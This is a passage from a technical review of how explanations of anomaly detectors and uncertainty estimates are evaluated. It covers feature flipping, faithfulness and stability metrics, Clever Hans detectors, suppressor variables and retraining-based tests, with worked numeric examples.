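| Feature with the largest error | 0.0197 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| Features named using SHAP | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Features named using LIME | 0.0189 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| Random features | 0.0181 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |

Of the four replacements, the one based on SHAP gave the lowest anomaly score in every column, but the comparison with random features shows that some of the reductions mean little. On the credit card data, the score fell by 31% with SHAP and 25% with LIME. LIME's explanations would have looked useful without the random comparison, in which the score fell by 28%.

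Antwarg and colleagues write that SHAP reduced the score on both datasets with either kind of replacement. On the network data, however, replacing values with averages raised the score from 0.0005 to 0.0006 with SHAP, and by much more with the other methods. An average value can still be unusual in combination with the rest of the record.

### The sound of a wood planer

Replacing features with the detector's own reconstruction can avoid such combinations. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, using ten-second recordings of an industrial wood planer, some containing faults such as broken or stuck boards. The detector is an autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct the sound of normal operation, so its reconstruction of an abnormal recording estimates how that moment would have sounded without the fault.

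The researchers take the parts of the recording that an explanation highlights, replace them with the reconstruction, and run the detector again. The faithfulness score is

FF = max(1 − E₂/E₁, 0),

where E₁ is the original reconstruction error and E₂ is the error after the replacement. If the error falls from 10 to 4, the score is 0.6. If the error stays the same or rises, the score is 0.

They also had annotations for 46 faulty recordings, marking the seconds in which the fault was audible. This let them compare six explanation methods on faithfulness and on agreement with the annotations, which they measured with an F-score. They applied each method to a standard autoencoder and to a "masked" one, which was trained to fill in hidden patches of a sound's spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time).

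The two scores partly agree. Both were higher for explanations of the masked autoencoder than for those of the standard one, whichever method produced them. For the masked autoencoder, the error map, which shows where the reconstruction error is largest, had the best faithfulness and was also reliable at finding the annotated seconds. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using one of the network's internal layers, did worst overall. The scores rank the methods in between differently. Saliency maps, which use the slope of the error, agreed best with the annotations, at 0.63. Integrated Gradients and a related method, GradSHAP, were more faithful but less precise at locating the fault.

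The error map's high faithfulness is expected. The map marks the places with the largest error, and the test replaces them with a version that the autoencoder can usually rebuild well, which removes most of that error. The other methods' success is better evidence because their explanations are not taken directly from the error.

One version of the faithfulness test also depends on the annotations. It replaces whole seconds of sound, but only highlighted seconds that overlap an annotated fault. If the detector had reacted to a noise outside the annotated faults, an explanation that correctly pointed to that noise would get no credit for it. Elrashid and colleagues chose this restriction to keep the test to plausible faults, but it makes the score partly a test against a known cause. Their other version replaces individual moments of sound and doesn't use the annotations.

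### Changing content instead of features

When an explanation describes the content of an image or video, it is less obvious what to change to test it. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. The researchers labelled an average of about 22 features per image category as signs of an anomaly and about 41 as distractors. Suppressing the anomaly features lowered the scores of anomalous images more than those of normal ones, and amplifying them had the opposite effect. Changing the distractors affected both types of image similarly. These results support the labels as a group, but a minority of features produced the largest effects, so any one label may have little to do with the score.

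D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, removed events from surveillance footage of crimes and accidents. They represented each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, such as police officers, an arrest and the suspect's restraint. A generator then rebuilt the detector's input with parts of the graph missing. Removing the events that led to an outcome lowered the AUROC of six detectors by 4.2 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing the same number of random items changed AUROC by less than 1.5 points, although the typical random deletion altered the input about as much.

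This comparison shows that the detectors were not reacting only to the amount of change. But the difference appeared only when the researchers had trained the model that encodes the graph to respond strongly to the removal of outcomes. Without that training, both kinds of removal had similarly small effects. If such an audit finds no effect, the removal may have been too weak to reveal what the detector relies on. The figures also describe each detector's behaviour over a whole dataset, so they cannot confirm the explanation of a single alarm.

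One way to test written explanations is to change the text the model reads. In a test called Entropy-CCT, Sun inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input of the fact-checking CLUE, measures the absolute change in the entropy of the verdict, and records whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. If adding "allegedly" to the evidence raises the entropy from 0.57 to 1.2, a faithful explanation should usually mention "allegedly". An added word that barely changes the entropy should appear in explanations less often. The score rises when explanations mention the words that most affect the model's uncertainty, but it doesn't check whether they describe those effects correctly.

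D'Amicantonio and Bondarev asked Holmes-VAU, a model that scores and describes videos, about footage of a robbery, then repeated the request with an instruction to ignore a particular person. The written explanation changed, but the anomaly score stayed almost the same. The score therefore did not depend on the explanation, even though the same model produced both.

### Five properties of an uncertainty attribution

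Schiller and colleagues argue that one score is not enough and propose measuring five properties: correctness, consistency, continuity, compactness and conveyance. They treat feature flipping as the measure of correctness.

Consistency means that the same input should always get the same explanation. The researchers compute the attributions u for an input, repeat the calculation M times with different random seeds, and average the similarity:

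repeatability = (1/M) Σ sim(u, uₘ).

They measure similarity with cosine similarity, which compares the attributions themselves, and rank correlation, which compares only the order of the features. A score of 1 on either measure is a perfect match.

Continuity means that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Schiller and colleagues make up to 50 slightly altered versions x′ of an input x, keep those with nearly the same uncertainty, and look for the largest relative change:

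RIS = max ‖(u′ − u)/u‖ / ‖(x′ − x)/x‖.

RIS stands for relative input stability, and lower values are better. If a 1% change in the input produces a 20% change in the attributions, RIS is 20. A small minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero.

Compactness means that an explanation should be short. Its measure is the entropy of the attributions, which the researchers call complexity:

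complexity = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution. The shares of 6%, 93% and 1% in the three-sensor example give 0.30. Equal shares would give the maximum for three features, ln 3 = 1.10.

Conveyance has two measures. For relative rank improvement (RRI), the researchers move a feature four standard deviations above its average and check whether it rises in the ranking:

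RRI = (old rank − new rank) / old rank.

A feature that rises from fifth to first scores 0.8, and one that falls from first to third scores −2.

Uncertainty conveyance similarity (UCS) compares the attributions with an estimate calculated from the network's internals. With dropout, each neuron has a probability p of being off, so its activation a varies by a known amount. If eᵢ is feature i's share of an ordinary attribution, its variance should be roughly

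p(1 − p) Σ (∂eᵢ/∂aⱼ)² aⱼ²,

where the sum runs over the neurons. UCS is the similarity between these estimates and the attributions obtained by actually running the network many times. Both sides of the comparison use the same attribution method, however. A high UCS shows that the variance is close to its theoretical value, but the method could still be wrong about how the network makes its predictions.

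### How the methods compare

Schiller and colleagues applied these measures to the simple version of Bley and colleagues' method, using different feature attributions as its starting point. Their datasets were Wine Quality, which has 11 features, and MNIST. They divided each dataset into five parts, used each part once for testing, and explained 100 inputs from it. They obtained multiple predictions with dropout and with dropconnect, which switches off connections instead of neurons. The results for Wine Quality with dropout were:

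| Measure | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Input × Gradient | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability, cosine | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, rank | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| RIS (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
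| RRI | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| UCS, rank | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

Schiller and colleagues had expected SHAP and LIME to do badly. Both rely on random sampling, so their attributions vary even when the model's prediction does not, and Bley and colleagues' method treats this variation as disagreement between the models. SHAP gave all 11 features nearly equal attributions, with a complexity of 2.378 against a maximum of ln 11 = 2.398. Small random differences therefore decided the order of the features, and two runs on the same input produced practically unrelated rankings, with a rank repeatability of 0.005. Its cosine repeatability was still 0.964 because the attributions were nearly equal in every run.

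Because SHAP's order was near-random, its score is also an accidental baseline for feature flipping. LRP scored only about 9% better than SHAP. With dropconnect, the best method, Integrated Gradients, scored about 5% better. Methods with repeatable rankings therefore do score higher on this proxy measure, but not by much, and Schiller and colleagues' own checks of the measure's reliability had mixed results.

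The RRI results are more decisive than they look. Because the researchers shifted each of the 11 features in turn, the original ranks always ran from 1 to 11, which limits the possible averages. The average would be 0.73 if the shifted feature always moved to first place, about −0.65 if its new rank were random, and −2.02 if it always came last. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each feature by the slope of the output, both scored 0.719, so they nearly always put the shifted feature first. LIME nearly always put it last. SHAP's −0.498 is close to the random average, although Schiller and colleagues interpret negative scores as a sign that the shifted features fell in the ranking.

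On MNIST, the researchers left out LIME and ordinary SHAP because they take too long to compute, and used GradientSHAP instead. The remaining methods had similar feature-flipping scores, between 0.745 and 0.749 with dropout and between 0.490 and 0.512 with dropconnect. All had a rank repeatability of 1.000. They all had negative RRI scores when the researchers inverted the colours of small patches of the image. These negative scores may be due to a fault in the attributions or in the test.

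### Why stability and brevity are not evidence of truth

There are good reasons to want stable explanations. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, argue that a weather forecasting system becomes less dependable if routine variations in the data change its explanations but not its predictions. They also point out that if the data already includes a temperature in Celsius, adding the same temperature in Fahrenheit should not change which factor appears important. Their stability score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation after a small disturbance.

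An explanation that never changes has Δ = 0 and gets a perfect score of 1. Yeh and colleagues found the same problem with their own measure of stability, on which a "vacuous constant explanation" scores best. They therefore measure stability separately from infidelity.

In the three-sensor example, suppose a program blames every alarm entirely on vibration without consulting the detector. Its explanations would have ideal scores for consistency, continuity and compactness, because they are perfectly repeatable, do not change when the input does, and have a complexity of zero. Feature flipping exposes the problem, because resetting vibration, then pressure, then temperature gives a normalised area of 0.79, compared with 0.20 for the order temperature, vibration, pressure.

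SHAP's results on Wine Quality show that this can happen in practice. SHAP had the best RIS of the five methods with both dropout and dropconnect, even though its rankings were almost random. Attributions that are nearly equal for every input change little when the input changes.

Instability is more informative, because if the model and the input stay the same but the ranking changes from run to run, at most one of the rankings can be right. Yeh and colleagues also found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs often made it both more stable and more faithful, as long as they didn't average too much. But a model can change its behaviour between two similar inputs. If a detector ignores temperature below 30°C and relies on it above, a faithful explanation has to change at 30°C, and RIS would give it a worse score for that change.

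Compactness has a similar limitation, because a model's uncertainty may come from many features. On MNIST with dropconnect, LRP gave the most compact explanations but had the worst feature-flipping score, while GradientSHAP gave the least compact and had the best score. The scores differed only slightly, but they give no reason to think that the most compact explanations were the most faithful.

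## Who is at fault when an explanation misses the known cause

In the three-sensor example, the answer "temperature" does well on feature flipping but fails a test against the planted vibration fault. A mismatch like this has three possible culprits:

- The explanation method may have described the detector wrongly.
- The detector may have responded to something other than the fault.
- The label may be wrong or incomplete. The engineer recorded only the vibration fault, although the machine was also far hotter than usual.

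Here the formula shows that the detector is at fault, because it makes no allowance for hot weather. A neural network has no formula that anyone can read this way, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, finds this difficulty in almost every kind of test. Even in forward simulation, people may predict a model's output badly because they know little about the subject, not because the explanation is poor. Tests on models simple enough to read avoid the problem. Logistic regression, for example, adds up one term per feature to get the logarithm of the odds, and these terms can serve as the correct attributions. But people mostly need explanations for models they cannot read, and a method that works on logistic regression may fail on those.

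*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that when an explanation looks wrong, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly exposed a fault in the model. Looking at the explanation does not show which. Sometimes the method is at fault. *Feature salience* (2026) found that attributions for images depend mainly on structural properties of the image that are unrelated to the associations the model learned. Studies of anomaly detectors have also found faults in the detectors themselves.

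### Replacing the detector

Siddiqui and colleagues separated the detector's effect from the explanation method's by running the same methods with a different detector. Their score counts how many features a simulated analyst needs to recognise an anomaly. On three of their seven datasets (concrete, yeast and wine), the analyst needed significantly more features with even the best method than with the best possible choice of features.

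The researchers considered three possible reasons for this gap. The method may have selected the wrong features, or the detector's definition of an outlier may have differed from what the analyst considered an anomaly. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the best possible selection could be a completely different set of features at each step, while an explanation could only add features to those already listed.

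They then replaced the detector with an oracle, which used the analyst's own estimate of the probability that a record is normal. Suppose a network intrusion has an unusual duration and an unusual port number, but the analyst can recognise it only from the port number. The ordinary detector rates the duration as more abnormal, so an explanation of that detector lists the duration first and the analyst needs both features. An explanation of the oracle lists the port number first, so the analyst needs only that feature.

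With the oracle, the sequential marginal method almost matched the best possible result on six of the seven datasets. The method was unchanged and could still only add to its list, so neither the method nor that restriction can explain much of the original gap. Most of the gap came from the mismatch between detector and analyst.

This does not prove that the detector was wrong. The analyst is also just a trained classifier, and the oracle removed the disagreement by using the analyst's estimates. Using these estimates also made the task easier, because the method then minimised the same probability that the test measures, which guaranteed that the first feature it chose was the best possible one.

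The dropout methods did consistently worse than the marginal ones even with the oracle, and much worse on several datasets. The detector can't explain this gap, so the methods are at least partly at fault.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A detector can flag the right inputs because of the wrong features. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really responding to people's gestures. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for it in three detectors:

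- Kernel density estimation (KDE) rates an image by its distance from the training images.
- An autoencoder rates it by the reconstruction error.
- A deep one-class model rates it by its distance from a central point among the features that a neural network extracts.

The researchers used MVTec AD and a set of handwritten digits with known corruptions. They explained each anomaly score with a method related to LRP, then measured the cosine similarity between the explanation and the annotated defect. Their "Clever Hans score" is the detection AUROC minus this similarity. The table shows the highest score for each detector, with all figures on a scale of 0 to 100.

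| Detector | Product | Detection AUROC | Similarity to annotation | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| KDE | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |

In one photograph, a bottle had a large contamination at its centre, but the autoencoder's score came from fine details near the edge. In another, a zipper had come open, but the deep model's score came mostly from the border between the fabric and the white background. A faithful explanation of these detectors should miss the annotated defect, so a test against the annotation would penalise it.

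The Clever Hans score alone cannot establish this, because a poor explanation method would produce the same gap. Cosine similarity is also lower when an explanation covers only part of a defect. An explanation that evenly highlights 4% of the defect's pixels and nothing else scores 20, about the same as the toothbrush result.

The detectors' formulas provide better evidence. Kauffmann and colleagues show that for images with many pixels, KDE's score is approximately the squared distance from the average training image, plus a constant. Suppose the stripes on a wooden board make 10,000 pixels differ from the average by 0.2, and a small hole makes 100 pixels differ by 1. The stripes add 400 to the score and the hole adds 100, so an accurate explanation attributes 80% of that increase to the stripes.

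The hole may still have caused the alarm. If the stripes add about 400 to every board's score and the alarm limit is 450, only boards with a hole exceed the limit. It would then be too harsh to say the detector raised the alarm for the wrong reason. The stripes account for most of the score, but the hole accounts for the difference between this board and a normal one, which is what an inspector wants to know.

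Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested a suspected fault directly. Their detector, D2Neighbors, gives each image an anomaly score based on its squared distance from the most similar training images. It achieved an F1 above 0.9 on five types of MVTec product. The explanations mostly highlighted the defects, but part of the anomaly score came from the background, mostly from high-frequency detail (rapid changes between neighbouring pixels).

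If the detector depends on such detail, smoothing the images should make it perform worse. The researchers switched to a resizing algorithm that smooths images as it shrinks them, which improves their quality. They also added a blur step to the detector to stop it from using fine detail. They ran the same test on PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing |
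|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. A version that gave small background differences more weight, by using absolute differences instead of squared ones, dropped even further, from 0.93 to 0.74. This is strong evidence that the explanations revealed a real weakness, because the researchers used them to predict a failure and then produced it. However, some of the loss may be due to calibration. Smoothing lowered the anomaly score of every image, so a lower alarm limit might have caught some of the missed defects.

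Comparing the explanations with the annotations would probably not have revealed the problem, because an outline shows only where a defect is. An explanation can therefore match the known cause fairly well even when the detector has a serious fault, such as depending too much on fine detail.

### Features that help without being related to the outcome

A mismatch can also occur when the model is perfect and the explanation describes it accurately. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues this using suppressor variables, features with no statistical relation to the outcome that help a model remove noise from another feature. For example, a disease may affect blood pressure but be equally common at all ages. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can detect the disease better if it also has the patient's age.

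Suppose the engineers from the three-sensor example build a new detector that uses an outdoor thermometer to correct for hot weather. The machine's temperature depends on the weather and on a bearing that adds 6 degrees when it is faulty. The detector subtracts the outdoor reading from the machine's reading and raises an alarm if the difference is above 3 degrees. Each reading below is given in degrees above or below its value for a healthy machine on an average day.

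| Day | Machine thermometer | Outdoor thermometer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, healthy | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Cold, faulty | −4 | −10 | 6 |
| Hot, healthy | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hot, faulty | 16 | 10 | 6 |

The difference is exactly the heat from the fault. The outdoor thermometer alone gives no information about the bearing, and an alarm limit on the machine thermometer alone can be right on at most three of the four days. Setting the outdoor reading to 0 every day raises the detector's mean squared error from 0 to 100, and setting the machine reading to 0 raises it to 118. A faithful explanation therefore has to credit both thermometers almost equally, although only one is related to the fault.

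In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a problem with the same structure and proved that a model's slopes and feature flipping both give importance to the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals among the other methods that do so.

Haufe and colleagues propose that an explanation used for purposes such as diagnosing models or making scientific discoveries should give importance only to features statistically related to the outcome. Pattern is one method that meets this condition here. It uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, and over the four days that covariance is 9 for the machine thermometer and 0 for the outdoor one.

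Whether the detector "uses" the outdoor temperature depends on what changes. Editing only the outdoor reading changes the output, but if the weather gets 5 degrees warmer, both readings rise and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues make a similar observation about their own example and question whether it makes sense to say that a model uses a feature.

A developer would still need to know about the outdoor thermometer. If it got stuck at −10 on a hot day, the difference would be 20 and the alarm would go off even though the machine was healthy. The stuck thermometer would then be the known cause, but Pattern, calculated from the four days in the table, would give it no importance.

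For other users, crediting a suppressor can be dangerous. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a blood test for diabetes in which the patient has ignored instructions not to eat breakfast. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. Carbohydrate averages 60, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they ate. If the reading is 139, the probability of diabetes is 91% after an average breakfast but only 0.3% after one with C = 110, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading.

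Shapley values therefore treat a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is the correct way to interpret the test, but a patient could take it to mean large breakfasts prevent diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that gives breakfast no importance, but it requires someone to supply a diagram of which variables cause which.

They also argue that examining each feature separately is not enough. Suppose two valves are each open half the time, independently of each other, and a fault occurs when exactly one is open. Neither valve's position alone is related to the fault, but the two together determine it. The condition Haufe and colleagues propose would assign no importance to either valve.

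### When the answer key is wrong

Testers can be wrong about a feature's role even when the feature is related to the outcome. Schiller and colleagues use their example of the very large house to criticise Brown and Talbert's test, which compared uncertainty with negative feature attributions. The test assumes that a feature that makes a prediction uncertain should also count against that prediction.

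In the five-model ensemble from the previous section, the house's size accounted for 81% of the price on average, and for about 94% of the variance. A test that passes an explanation only if the uncertain feature lowers the price would mark a correct explanation as wrong, although neither the explanation nor the ensemble is at fault.

A benchmark can also be too lenient. If size is its known cause of the uncertainty, a method that explains only the price will pass, because it also ranks size first. To tell explanations of the uncertainty from explanations of the price, the experimenter needs a feature that affects the uncertainty but not the prediction, such as x2 in the earlier two-feature generator.

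### Explaining the model or finding the fault

Critics of tests that use known causes object that a model may not have used the planted cause, in which case a faithful explanation should not name it. Experimenters can check what the model uses before they test the explanation. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features responsible for the outcome in the data from those that influence the model. They use artificial birds made of six parts, such as a beak and wings. They measure how much a part matters to the model by removing it and recording how far the output falls. The training data include birds with missing parts, so such inputs are not new to the model.

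Removing one part of the input at a time and measuring the change in the model's output correctly shows how each part affects that output, even for a poor model. One study did this with a classifier whose F1 score was only 0.63. The method can miss redundant features, however, such as a beak and wings that are each enough to identify the bird.

This defence also removes part of the appeal of known causes. When experimenters find the correct answer by changing the model's input, the test measures faithfulness, and the artificial data mainly make the changes realistic. In the three-sensor example, the correct answer would be "temperature". Experimenters can instead modify the training data so that the model learns to use a chosen feature, but *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that this limits them to mechanisms they know how to induce.

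The other argument for judging explanations against known causes is that some users, such as a mechanic with a machine to repair, do not care how the detector works. This is a good reason to test whether a method finds faults, but not to call a faithful explanation incorrect. If the detector hardly responded to the vibration, no accurate description of the detector can lead the mechanic to it. The mechanic needs a diagnosis of the machine, which could come from a separate method, such as Feng's rules for normal records. Judging that diagnosis by its faithfulness to the detector would make little sense.

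*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly argues that neither of two ways of calculating Shapley values is right in general, and that the choice depends on the application. The conflict becomes a practical problem when a monitoring system gives the developer and the mechanic the same list of features without indicating which question the list is meant to answer.

### An experiment that would assign the blame

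An experimenter who plants a fault also has the original reading, and can restore it and run the detector again. Comparing the result with the explanation narrows down the culprit:

| Does restoring the reading greatly lower the score? | Does the explanation name the planted feature? | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The explanation and the detector both pass |
| Yes | No | The explanation method is at fault |
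| No | No | The detector did not use the fault, so the explanation may be faithful |
| No | Yes | The explanation matches the label but not the detector |

In the three-sensor example, restoring the vibration reading hardly lowers the score, so the explanation method is not at fault for leaving it out. If several features might be redundant, the experimenter should also restore them in combination. For uncertainty due to missing training data, the equivalent test is to add the missing data and retrain the model, as Bley and colleagues did with pictures of people wearing eyeglasses.

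The experimenter should then test several explanation methods on several detectors, using the same faults for each and including one detector simple enough to read. If a method gives the wrong answer for that simple detector, the problem is in the method. If every method misses a fault on one detector but finds it on the others, the problem is probably in that detector. If every method misses the fault on every detector, the experimenter should check whether the label is right and whether the fault was large enough to matter.

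Changing the detector would also show that the original one flagged the faulty machine only because the day was hot. If a correction for hot weather reduced the temperature deviation from 4 to 0.5, the anomaly score would fall to 1.5, and vibration would supply 67% of it. A faithful explanation would then name the planted fault, but the score would be below the alarm limit of 10, so there would be no alarm to explain.

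## Whether proxy measures capture faithfulness

An experimenter who planted a fault can restore the original reading, and the repaired input will be realistic. Feature flipping has no original reading to restore, so the tester has to choose a value for each feature they replace. The resulting input may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data.

This problem also affects tests of ordinary predictions. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that evaluators usually delete words or replace features with fixed values, and argues for replacements that keep the input realistic. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical classifier that shifts towards the answer "healthy" when parts of an image are masked, even though the tumour is still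 visible.

The problem is worse for uncertainty and anomaly scores, because they are supposed to rise when an input is unfamiliar. The better a model is at recognising unfamiliar inputs, the more the test itself changes the score it is measuring.

### How replacing a feature can raise the uncertainty

Suppose two models price houses, and every house in their training data has one room per 25 square metres. The first model values a house at $3,000 per square metre. The second values it at $75,000 per room and takes off $10,000 if the house is old. For a new house of 100 square metres with four rooms, both give $300,000.

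An old house of 400 square metres has only 14 rooms. The models price it at $1.2 million and $1.04 million, so the variance is 6,400 (in thousands of dollars, squared). The mismatch between size and number of rooms accounts for $150,000 of the $160,000 gap, and age accounts for the other $10,000. A good explanation should therefore rank size and number of rooms above age. The table shows the variance as a tester replaces each feature with its typical value.

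| Features replaced | Good order: size, rooms, age | Bad order: age, size, rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 1 | 136,900 | 5,625 |
| 2 | 25 | 140,625 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the size creates a house of 100 square metres with 14 rooms, and the variance rises to 21 times its original value. Replacing the age lowers the variance by 12%. A tester who replaced only the top feature would therefore prefer the bad explanation. The good order has a normalised area of 7.3 over the whole curve and the bad order 7.8, so the good order scores only 6% better, and most of both scores comes from a house that the tester invented.

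Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that replacing features can add new uncertainty. Their feature-flipping scores for Wine Quality with dropout were all above 1. If the scores are relative to the original uncertainty, as their discussion suggests, the replacements raised the uncertainty on average.

The choice of inputs is another possible reason. Schiller and colleagues explained randomly chosen inputs, many of which presumably had little uncertainty to remove. Suppose one input has an uncertainty of 1 and another has 3, and replacing all their features brings both to a typical value of 2. The ratios of new to original uncertainty are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 even if every input is realistic. Bley and colleagues explained only the 100 most uncertain inputs, and all their scores on the same dataset were below 0.65.

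Comparing the explanation's ranking with a random order of removing inputs is a partial safeguard. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains predictions by Earth-system models, averages three random orders and also tests removing the inputs with the largest values first. But a random order may disturb the input by a different amount than the explanation's order does. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking pixels lowers an image classifier's score partly because it leaves isolated pixels, not just because it removes information. The study therefore added a fairer comparison that masks random pixels within the area the explanation highlighted.

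*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that removing top-ranked features hardly changed predictions for inputs with high epistemic uncertainty, and concludes that explanations of these inputs are less faithful. The removal test itself may instead work less well on inputs that are already unfamiliar, which are also the inputs for which people most need an explanation of uncertainty.

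### More realistic replacements

Conditional resampling draws each replacement from the values that usually accompany the remaining features. Bley and colleagues did this with a kernel density estimate, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the input. This helps when the training data contain similar examples, but there are often few for uncertain inputs.

Suppose the largest house in the training data has eight rooms and 200 square metres. The tester replaces the 14-room house's size with a value based on training houses with a similar number of rooms. With a kernel one room wide, the eight-room house gets 665 times the weight of a seven-room house, so the replacement will be close to 200 square metres. The models then give $600,000 and $1.04 million, a variance of 48,400, which is still more than seven times the original.

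Conditional resampling can also hide a feature's effect. For example, two sensors with a correlation of 0.95 might both read three standard deviations above average because a machine is overloaded. Their squared Mahalanobis distance is 9.2. Resetting the first sensor to its average raises the squared distance to 92. Resetting it to 2.85 standard deviations above average, its expected value given the second sensor, lowers the squared distance only to 9.0. This avoids the large increase but makes either sensor look irrelevant when it is reset, because the test now measures what that sensor adds to the information in the other.

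For images, Schiller and colleagues blur the top-ranked pixels, which removes detail but keeps the broad structure. This method assumes that the model does not react to blur itself, but the anomaly detector D2Neighbors did. With a detector like that, blurring almost any region could lower the anomaly score and make an explanation look faithful.

Testers can also fill the gap left by removed pixels with plausible content. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts. When the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest were removed, the classifier's score fell fastest at first and then stalled. The paper connects this with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a network. The test can therefore give misleading results even when the gaps are filled smoothly.

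A trained generator could produce more realistic content, but the test would then depend on the generator. Bley and colleagues object that CLUE's explanations can inherit its generator's biases, and the same objection applies to a generator used for testing. For example, if an explanation covers half of a scratch, the generator might use the remaining half to redraw the covered part.

Schiller and colleagues suggest that relative rank improvement (RRI) could instead change inputs only along the data manifold, the set of realistic inputs. In the house example, size and rooms would have to change together. This would prevent the spike, but the tester could no longer tell which of the two features mattered more. It also conflicts with RRI's purpose, which is to make one feature unfamiliar and see whether it rises in the ranking. A realistic change might not make the model any less certain.

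### Retraining the model

Remove and retrain (ROAR) deletes the top-ranked features from the training data and trains a new model on what is left, so inputs with missing features are no longer off-distribution. If the new model is much less accurate, the deleted features were important.

Retraining requires a new model for every explanation method. The new model can also learn to recognise the class from the shape of the removed pixels, for example if removing the highlighted pixels from each handwritten seven leaves a hole shaped like a seven. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) adds that the retrained model is not the one in use. This matters especially for epistemic uncertainty, because it reflects what a model has not learned, which changes with the training data.

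Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, propose a method that needs less computation. They train one copy of the model further on inputs with random parts masked, without using any explanation, so that the masks cannot leak information. They then remove a random selection of the top-ranked features, never exceeding the share of the input that was masked in training, and measure how far the copy's accuracy falls. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and the limit is 10%. If an explanation highlights 400 pixels and the tester wants to remove half of them, F-Fidelity removes 100 instead of 200.

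Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of random noise to explanations from established methods. A good measure should rank the explanations from least to most noisy. In the table, 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse. SmoothGrad Squared and Grad-CAM are the explanation methods, and CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are sets of small photographs.

| Measure | SmoothGrad Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet |
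|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, original model | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, noisier explanations generally scored better under ordinary removal. One reason may be that Grad-CAM highlights solid regions, while noise scatters the removed pixels across the image, which does more damage. When the researchers kept the top-ranked pixels and removed others, all four measures ranked the explanations correctly in all three cases. The fault therefore lies in removing the top-ranked pixels, which feature flipping also does.

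Ordinary removal did about as well as F-Fidelity on text. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first checking how much accuracy the model loses when random features are masked. If it loses little, the simpler removal test is enough.

These results all concern classifier accuracy, and F-Fidelity may be harder to adapt to uncertainty. Training on masked inputs could remove the uncertainty the tester wants to explain, much as Bley and colleagues' extra training pictures reduced the uncertainty due to eyeglasses. The tester should at least check that the copy and the original model are equally uncertain about unmasked inputs.

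### An early warning about reliability

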